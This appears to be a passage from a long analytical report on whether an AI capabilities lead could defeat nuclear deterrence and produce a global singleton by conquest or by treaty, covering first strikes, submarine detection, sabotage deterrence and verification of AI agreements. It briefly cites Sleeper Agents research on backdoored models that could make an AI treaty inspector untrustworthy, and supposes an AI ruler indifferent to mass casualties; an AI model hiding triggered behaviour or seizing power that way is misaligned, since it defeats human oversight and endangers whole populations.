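The attempts would not be independent. If a new sensor could find one submarine of a certain type, it could probably find the others too, and if the enemy had learned to fool the sensor, it might miss them all. The chance of complete success could therefore be much higher than in the table. But success would depend on whether the sensor worked as well in war as in peacetime, which the attacker could not be sure of beforehand.

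Disabling the command network is also difficult. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Some states have also prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could set off retaliation if the leadership was dead, and Russia reportedly still has it. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on these networks is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker here. Even if it only delayed the response, the attacker would have more time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

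Intercepting missiles is difficult because a warhead travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, and a missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States. Missiles can also release decoys, which cost much less than the interceptors they attract. Winter-Levy estimated that a system that might stop North Korea's small arsenal would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

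### Pimpale's case for a cheaper first strike

Govind Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the cost of stopping second strikes has protected them more than physical limits have. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country that relies on missile defence will run out of money before its enemy does. But if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, interceptors might cost only $100,000. A rival without such AI would still pay $1 million for each missile, so the defender would gain the advantage.

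Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% of spending at one and 48% at the other, and administration and sales about a fifth at both. If AI did all this work for free, the companies would still have to pay to make and launch their products, which took 51% and 31% of their spending. A tenfold cut in total costs would therefore also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80%.

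Some cost savings might come from scale alone. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, the devices satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. They can cost over $100,000 although the parts may cost only a few thousand, because so few are made that the price of each has to cover a large share of the cost of design and testing. Anyone who ordered 100,000 could spread those costs, with or without advanced AI, so a rival that built on the same scale could get this part of the saving too.

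With cheaper hardware, the leader could build several very large systems to find and destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which can see through cloud and darkness, would look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers. Other satellites would search the upper ocean with lasers, and underwater drones would follow any submarines detected. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which would cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to consider a strike.

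The leader would still expect to miss some weapons, so it would need missile defence. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming the enemy used no decoys. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

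Interceptors in orbit keep circling the Earth, so at any moment most are too far away to reach a particular missile while its engines are burning. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from the same area. This might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a good first strike, but not the whole Russian arsenal.

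This weakness also changes the cost-exchange ratio. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. A real intercontinental missile costs tens of millions of dollars. If a rival could build one for $50 million, each missile it added at a single site would cost it less than a third of what the leader would have to spend in response. To break even, the leader would need interceptors that cost about $31,000 each. Pimpale's cost reversal is therefore much less plausible for interceptors in orbit than for those on the ground, though ground-based interceptors have to cope with decoys.

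Pimpale's best argument for the attacker is surprise. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port, where satellites can see them. An attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. If three were at sea and it had a 99% chance of destroying each, it would have a 97% chance of destroying them all. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could land in under 10 minutes, and Pimpale thinks leaders need at least 15 to assess a warning and order retaliation. But a suspicious rival could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons without any new technology.

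### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies listen for them, but modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better computing is of limited help in finding submarines. A search system decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound came from a submarine, and nearly all the sounds come from something else. A system that makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one case out of 10,000 will produce 2,400 false alarms a day. Making it less sensitive reduces the false alarms but also makes it miss quiet submarines. Better software improves this trade-off, but Stefanick expects the gains to be too small to make up for quieter submarines.

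Submarines also move. One sweep of an area with a perfect sensor is certain to find a stationary object, but a moving submarine may slip into water that the searcher has already checked. If the search is random, the chance of finding the submarine after searching for time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time one full sweep takes. That chance is 63% after one sweep's worth of searching, 95% after three, and 99% after 4.6. The searcher would also have to track each submarine it found until it had found the rest.

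New sensors could help find submarines. In certain conditions, radar satellites can detect a submarine's effect on the sea surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that they could reliably find missile submarines moving slowly at great depth. Pimpale says that satellite lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. He thinks continuous tracking would need underwater drones, which currently have limited endurance and trouble communicating without revealing themselves.

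Stefanick also thinks the defender benefits more from the same technology. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so the United States does not have to guard them closely. Russia and China keep theirs nearer home, in areas such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea. These areas are easier to search, but an attacker's drones would have to operate for months among the defender's aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. He expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years.

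Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reached a similar conclusion after studying quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics. Only AI that processes passive sonar data improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Other writers are more pessimistic about whether submarines can stay hidden. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s, and Graham and Singer describe a Chinese network meant to track American submarines from the seabed to space. Stefanick and Sanchez are more convincing about the technologies they studied, because the pessimists mostly describe what sensors might do once engineers have solved the known problems.

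Neither study rules out a detection method that nobody has thought of yet. There is also a partial precedent in the US Navy's success at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale says the Navy could follow almost all the Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, while Winter-Levy says its tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines and keeping more of them near home.

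### Silos and mobile launchers

Silos do not move, so an attacker mainly needs accuracy. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that an American submarine-launched missile had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. If each warhead has an 80% chance, two would destroy a silo 96% of the time and three would do so 99.2% of the time. An attacker targeting 300 silos could expect about 12 to survive with two warheads on each, and two or three to survive with three on each.

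Lieber and Press concluded that more accurate weapons and better sensors had made nuclear arsenals much easier to destroy than during the Cold War, even without advanced AI. Their argument is strong for silos. But a state can empty its silos by launching on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. Accuracy also does not help against a target the attacker has not located.

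AI probably helps an attacker find mobile launchers more than it helps find submarines. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an attacker has plenty of pictures to train recognition software. The attacker also already collects more satellite images than its analysts can study. Shorter missile flight times help too, because they give a launcher less time to move. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After 10 minutes, the area is one-ninth as large.

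Defenders can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, moving launchers at night or under cloud, and building decoys. If a state mixed 100 real launchers with 900 convincing decoys, an attacker that fired two warheads at each would need 2,000, more than the roughly 1,700 strategic warheads the United States has deployed. AI could help make the deception convincing. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that it could insert fake images into a satellite feed or control underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. The defender only has to make the attacker unsure, not fool it completely.

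### Would a leader give the order?

Nobody can rehearse a splendid first strike. The attacker cannot test its malware on the enemy's real launch network, because the enemy might think a war had started. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on that report, the president would have to risk many American cities on software that had never done the job before.

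How certain an attacker would want to be of disarming its rival depends on how much damage it could accept. Many academics hold that an attacker has effectively lost if 10% of the enemy's warheads get through, which for China would be 60 of about 600. American policy has long followed the other view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that the ability to limit the damage is worth having. A government that believes this might attack with less certainty of disarming its rival.

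Other rulers might accept even more damage. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI system could restore itself from backups, so it might not mind losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. A dictator whose economy ran on machines would have less practical need for his citizens. Either ruler would need a smaller technological lead than a democracy to have a decisive strategic advantage.

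The leader might not have to attack. It could build its systems openly, and Pimpale thinks a rival convinced it would lose might give in. But doubt would then work against the leader, because the rival would have to believe both that a strike would succeed and that the president was confident enough in it to order it.

The forum essay suggests making many small demands instead, none of them worth a nuclear war, while weakening the rival with propaganda and untraceable attacks. This has some appeal, because the Soviet Union broke up with its nuclear arsenal intact. However, nobody knows in advance which small demand would lead to war. The fifteen Soviet successor states also remained independent, and Russia kept the weapons.

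### Can a lead open faster than a rival can respond?

Most people in this debate agree that a rival could protect its arsenal if it had enough time. Winter-Levy says the question is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If it does, there will be a period in which the leader could strike and the rival could not reliably retaliate.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to become able to carry out the strike. The United States government estimates that China had somewhat over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by the middle of 2024, so China can triple its arsenal in about four years, roughly the time Pimpale's attacker would need to build its systems. He replies that the leader's AI would design answers to countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones, and that the rival would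 pay more for each step.

Speed would help the leader more in some parts of the plan than in others. Software that finds launchers in images the leader already collects could improve within weeks, and the rival might never know. The leader could not hide the launch of 100,000 interceptors, because they would outnumber all the working satellites in orbit several times over. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as data centres, but a worried rival need not believe the disguise.

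A software intelligence explosion might last less than a year, but the leader would still need years to build the satellites, drones and interceptors. Governments are slow to trust new weapons, particularly when one mistake could destroy the country. A leader with a sudden breakthrough in software would probably find it easier to attack mobile launchers and the command network than to find submarines or intercept missiles. A rival could retaliate with its submarines alone. But if factories could double in size within weeks, even this protection might disappear.

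The outcome also depends on the rival. China has its own AI industry and could use it to improve its defences, so the forum essay argues that the United States probably could not disarm it. Russia has a much larger arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so it could hold out for a long time but not catch up. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons to destroy and depend more on trade with larger countries. On this view, nuclear weapons give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its defences or catch up.

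The essay probably underrates low-technology defences, since Russia does not need advanced AI to hang netting over a road or keep more submarines at sea. Russia could also deliver weapons in ways that missile defence would not stop. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly cross an ocean, and a state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's ports before a war. Ukraine did something similar in 2025, when it hid small drones in lorries and used them to attack airfields deep inside Russia.

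### What fear of disarmament could do

A rival that expected the interceptors to make it vulnerable would have reason to build more warheads and put its forces on higher alert before they were ready. It might also let lower-ranking officers launch if they lost contact with the capital. These steps would make a successful first strike harder, and so a singleton by conquest less likely, but they would also make an accidental war more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but a state that expected an attack within ten minutes would have less time for such judgements.

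A rival could also attack first. If its leaders expected to be helpless in three years and then to lose their independence to the leading country, they might prefer to go to war while their weapons still worked, or at least to attack the factories and data centres that the leader's advantage depends on. They would only need to believe the forecast, so a false claim about a coming superweapon could be as dangerous as a true one. The Modern War Institute adds that uncertainty can restrain both sides, since a state that does not know how many enemy weapons would survive has less reason to strike.

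A war that started this way might reduce the number of great powers, but it would be a bad way to form a singleton. The winner would have lost many of its own cities, factories and data centres, and states that stayed out of the war could overtake it.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

If a large lead in AI could eventually defeat nuclear deterrence, rivals have a reason to prevent that lead. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argued that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival overwhelming power, and that these threats could keep the peace much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

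A state would begin with mild, secret measures, such as hacking a training run to make the model worse. If the rival carried on, the state could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres or power stations. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, so they are easier targets than submarines.

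Several critics doubt that a state could tell when its rival had crossed the line. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that watching another country's progress in AI is harder than the proposal assumes. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic bomb test, but an AI that had started to improve itself would leave no such trace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was sufficiently able to sabotage it.

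The threshold for sabotage is also hard to set. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, points out that the share of AI research done by AI grows a little at a time, so there may be no particular day on which sabotage becomes justified. Waiting until the research is fully automated would leave very little time to act if a software explosion followed.

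Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to act. They also think that threats can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no one seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a state knows when it has blacked out another country's power grid, whereas an AI company may not know in advance what its next model will be able to do.

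MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and in the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects without halting either. To deter a state that thought its survival depended on winning, the threat would have to extend to targets beyond AI, which could lead to war. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND add that a state loses its AI project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage.

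To prevent a singleton, however, sabotage only has to erase the leader's lead, not stop its project. If each side keeps slowing whichever project is ahead, both may reach advanced AI at about the same time. MIRI's objection matters more for its own aim of preventing anyone from building superhuman AI. Mutual sabotage would fail against a leader that had spread its work across many hidden or well-defended sites, or that was already so strong that rivals were too afraid of retaliation to bomb its data centres.

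The objection about escalation is harder to answer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat would work only if the important states already believed in it, and that someone will always be unaware of it. A government that saw a data centre as an ordinary business might treat an attack on it as the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps, talks and inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage anyway, but that does not show that a system of threats would be stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical that it would be. Neither the United States nor China is known to have adopted such a system as policy.

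### What a successful strike would leave undone

If the leader destroyed every nuclear weapon its main rival had, it could threaten the rival's cities without fear of nuclear retaliation, roughly as the United States could with the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. The threat would be far more frightening than it was then, because the leader would have many more warheads and would have just shown that it was willing to use them, so the rival might well surrender.

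Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a leader that was one of them would have eight others to disarm, some of which might be its allies. If it had an independent 95% chance of disarming each one without serious retaliation, its chance of succeeding against all eight would be about 66%. Attacking them one at a time would lower that chance, because after the first attack the rest would send their submarines to sea and disperse their launchers. An American strike on Russia would also alarm China and perhaps Britain and France, while a Chinese strike on the United States might bring in Britain and France under the NATO treaty. States without nuclear weapons could develop biological ones.

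The leader would also have to govern the losers, or at least keep them from rearming, since they would still know how to make missiles after theirs were destroyed. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had to accept United Nations inspectors, who spent years finding and dismantling its weapons programmes while Iraqi officials hid documents and equipment. Russia is nearly 40 times as large as Iraq and has far more nuclear scientists. To be sure that nobody there was building a bomb, the leader would need people or machines on the ground throughout the country, and it could not supply enough soldiers if it had to rely on them.

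## Could monitoring and automatic enforcement create a singleton by agreement?

Rivals who don't trust each other's promises might accept a common authority if it could check whether they kept the rules and automatically punish any that broke them. Creating a singleton this way could take much less effort than conquest. If Russia agreed to admit inspectors, for example, checking that it was not rearming could take far fewer people than an occupying power would need, because officials would open the doors and hand over the records.

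### An arms race with inspectors

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds it, each gets a payoff of 6. If both build it, each gets 2, because they have spent a lot of money and are no safer. If only one builds it, that state gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, since 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. So both build, and each gets 2 when it could have had 6.

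Now suppose the two states sign a treaty, and inspectors catch a cheating state with probability q. If they catch one, the other state starts building too, so the cheating state gets only 2, minus a penalty P. Cheating on an honest rival is then worth 10 − q(8 + P) on average. Honesty is worth 6, so honesty is the better choice if q is above 4/(8 + P).

A state that secretly built superintelligent AI might win far more than 10, since it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The table shows how often inspectors must catch cheats to make honesty the better choice, for prizes of 10 and 100.

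| Penalty | Detection needed, prize of 10 | Detection needed, prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 96% |
| 8 | 25% | 89% |
| 32 | 10% | 72% |
| 842 | 0.5% | 10% |

A guaranteed penalty also reduces the need for trust. If q is 60% and there is no penalty, a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. With a penalty of 8 and the same q, it does better by staying honest whatever its rival does. The main reason to make punishment automatic is that governments often hesitate to punish, because sanctions hurt their own companies. A penalty of 32 that they impose a quarter of the time deters no better than a guaranteed penalty of 8.

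Very harsh penalties cannot make up for poor inspections, though. Suppose the prize is 100, inspectors catch only 10% of cheats, and the penalty is 842. If the system wrongly punished an honest state just once in 200 times, an honest state would get 1.8 on average, less than the 2 it would get from an unrestricted arms race, so neither state would have a reason to sign. An agreement on a technology that might let its owner rule the world therefore needs inspectors who catch nearly every cheat before it finishes.

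### Bostrom's self-enforcing code

Bostrom's moral code, whose followers favour one another, could spread without a central enforcer. Suppose following the code means giving up 2 units of benefit, and followers give 10 units to anyone they recognise as a fellow follower. If they never make mistakes, joining is worthwhile once more than a fifth of the people one deals with are followers. If they judge correctly 80% of the time, outsiders receive some of the benefits by mistake, and joining is worthwhile only when more than a third are followers. At 60% accuracy, joining is never worthwhile. Better monitoring therefore lowers the share of followers the code needs before it spreads by itself.

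The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. Members agreed not to trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the restriction made joining worthwhile once enough others had joined. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol. A fund that paid poorer countries to comply also helped.

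The protocol had good monitoring too. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned gas, CFC-11, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and after the Chinese government acted, emissions fell. But the protocol covers only certain chemicals, and states would put up far more resistance to a code broad enough to govern the whole world.

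The same mechanism can also stop at two blocs, as in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and its allies traded mostly with one another. If half the world followed one code and half followed another, nobody would gain by switching, because everyone would already receive favours from their own side.

Bostrom also thought an agreement could be fairer than a race. If one state or small group won a decisive lead, it might take enormous resources for itself, whereas a singleton formed beforehand could share them more equally. States have less reason to share the more confident they are of winning, so better forecasts of who will win could make an agreement harder to reach.

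He expected a catastrophe to increase support, as the world wars increased support for the League of Nations and the United Nations. However, the victors of 1945 gave themselves vetoes, so the new organisation could not act against them. Covid is a less encouraging precedent. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, yet the pandemic agreement that its members adopted in 2025 expressly denies the WHO any power to order governments to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

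### The vulnerable-world argument

Bostrom gave a stronger reason for global governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes", an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

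Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no world authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them.

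In another of Bostrom's examples of a black ball, the danger comes from states rather than lone attackers. Whichever state strikes first can destroy its rivals safely, so each has reason to strike before the others do. Better policing cannot prevent this, but an authority above the states might. Bostrom saw four ways to make such a world safer: restrict technological development, prevent there being many people with widely varied motives, greatly improve policing, or establish effective global governance. He doubted that the first two would go far enough, so he concentrated on the others.

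Policing has to be worldwide to stop lone attackers. If one person in 100 million would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, there are about 80 such people in the world. Even if 99% of the population were perfectly policed, there would still be a 55% chance that at least one of them lived among the other 1%. A single state that refused to cooperate could therefore undo everyone else's work, which would give the others a reason to force it to take part.

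*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay cross-posted to the EA Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If only one person in 100 billion would do it, there would probably be nobody to stop, but no one has measured the true figure. The essay also questions whether technological development must continue. According to a summary of his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and worried about relying too much on governance.

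Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random. A car owner may have no idea which of thousands of parts has failed, but a mechanic knows where to look. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in the same way, so that governments can restrict the dangerous ones before anyone builds them, which would need much less surveillance. But the map would also show would-be destroyers where to look, and research bans would still need worldwide enforcement.

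Ćirković also argues that repression may create the people the police are meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance made ten times as many people want to destroy the world, it would have to stop more than 90% of them to reduce the danger. A novel is weak evidence for a factor of ten, but Ćirković is right that the number of such people is not fixed.

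Bostrom claimed only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons could outweigh. He had already described the main opposing reason in 2005, which is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and better-run countries provide an example.

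Even if Bostrom is right about the danger, his argument shows that global governance would be useful, not that states will agree to it. Averting the danger also does not always require a singleton. If the only black ball were a bomb that needed one rare material, an agency that controlled that material would be enough.

### Finding chips and data centres

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to find the computers that train it. Large clusters are hard to hide. A hundred thousand of the leading chips of 2024 need roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and Epoch AI already estimates the power of large data centres partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. A cluster of a thousand chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts and is easy to hide in an ordinary industrial building.

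A trusted server can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within four milliseconds cannot be more than 600 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to show which country its chips are in. Location checks could expose smuggling, but they would not show what the chips are doing.

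In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in its memory, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint came from a declared run. If 1% of a country's chips had saved a fingerprint from a secret run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, however many chips the country had.

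Inspectors can only sample chips they know about. By one estimate, smuggled chips supplied a fifth of China's AI computing power in late 2026, which suggests that a reliable register would be hard to compile. No government has adopted Shavit's scheme.

Limits on computing power would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that obeys a fixed limit can do nine times as much after two years. Someone would have to set each new limit, and the members would have to accept it.

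### Inspectors that reveal only whether a state kept the rule

States resist inspections partly because inspectors may steal secrets. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspectors would pass neutrons through it and through a warhead known to be real. The owner would load the detectors beforehand with the reverse of the expected pattern, so that a genuine warhead would produce a uniform result containing no information about its design.

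The inspectors would choose at random which detectors to use for which warhead. If the owner had prepared some of the detectors to suit a fake, each test would have at least a 50% chance of exposing it, and five tests would have about a 97% chance. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and two colleagues showed that the method worked on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has adopted it.

AI might do something similar for a much wider range of rules. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues, suggests using a capable model as a go-between that examines both sides' private data in a sealed computer, gives only a permitted type of answer, and keeps no memory. An AI inspector could read a laboratory's code and report only whether the laboratory had broken the rule. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but many well-chosen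 questions could reveal a lot, so the states would also have to agree on the questions.

The harder problem is whether both sides could trust the AI inspector. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can behave well until a hidden trigger appears, and governments have secretly rigged machines that others relied on, as with Crypto AG's cipher machines. If American engineers trained the inspector, China could reasonably suspect that it would ignore American violations. Building the inspector together would help, but neither side yet has a reliable way to prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

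### AI bound to a treaty

A machine could also carry out the punishment. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. A player in the arms race could submit a program that refrains from building if the other program is identical and builds otherwise. If both players submit this program, both refrain, and neither player can gain by changing its program. No outsider has to punish a change, because the other player's program detects it before moving and builds in response.

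Two states might do the same with AI systems that controlled part of their armed forces. The example depends on each state being able to read exactly what the other's program will do, which nobody can do with today's large models. A state could also keep other weapons that its program did not control.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a hypothetical institution that holds many matching copies of the same goals, and argue that it could begin as a treaty. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, AI systems could enforce its rules long after the governments that signed the treaty had ceased to exist.

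### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers is a useful comparison because it combined close inspection with almost automatic punishment. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. This lengthened the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, to give other governments time to react. Inspectors used electronic seals and instruments that continuously measured Iran's uranium enrichment levels.

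If a party to the 2015 nuclear deal complained that Iran had broken it, the old sanctions returned unless the United Nations Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which usually makes punishment harder, made it easier. The Baruch Plan had instead tried to abolish the veto on punishing violations.

The inspections worked well. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, but President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions anyway. About a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and that September Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure to restore United Nations sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognise.

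The Iran nuclear deal had ways to detect and punish cheating by Iran, but nobody could punish the United States for leaving. A singleton by agreement would need to be able to punish even its most powerful members for leaving. It would also need to detect cheating on AI at least as reliably as inspectors detected cheating on uranium enrichment, where they knew which sites and materials to watch.

### How far the United States and China had gone by late 2026

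American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the two sides would also discuss agreed procedures for runaway AI agents and dangerous non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong newspaper article *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

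Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could help each side understand the other's systems, and perhaps later check them, but they would give each side far less access than letting inspectors into a data centre.

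On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. According to the Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

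TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new promise. Monitoring it would be very difficult, because a person who presses a button whenever the software recommends an attack is technically involved, and an inspector could hardly tell this from real judgement by looking at the weapon.

The two governments also want different things from the talks. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump offered to work with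 China on safeguards but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Chinese advisers were no keener to slow down. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more caution on 30 November, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. At the same forum, another adviser, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation, according to the Turkish news article *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Aviation has had such rules for decades without states giving up control of their airspace.

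### Would such agreements grow into a singleton?

A large number of limited treaties would not amount to a singleton, partly because members can usually leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Britain left the European Union in 2020, even though EU members share a court and much of their law.

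Successful verification may also make a singleton unnecessary. In the arms race above, two states whose inspectors catch nearly every cheat can both refrain and get 6 each while remaining independent. From 2011 the United States and Russia checked each other's long-range nuclear forces under the New START treaty, with up to 18 inspections a year, and neither gave up any authority over its own government. The inspections made the rivalry safer while they lasted, but they stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

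States would have more reason to accept a common authority if inspections were good but not quite good enough to deter cheating on their own. For example, if cheating won a prize worth 100 and was detected 80% of the time, honesty would be the better choice only if cheaters also faced a substantial penalty. Two rival states could impose that penalty without a common authority by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, although this might start a war. Otherwise they would need an enforcer that could punish either of them, and so would have to be stronger than either.

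Such an enforcer might be a singleton even if its only task were to stop anyone from building a rival, since Bostrom's definition depends on what an agency could do. This is the most plausible way for a narrow agreement to produce a singleton, and it is also why cautious governments might refuse to sign.

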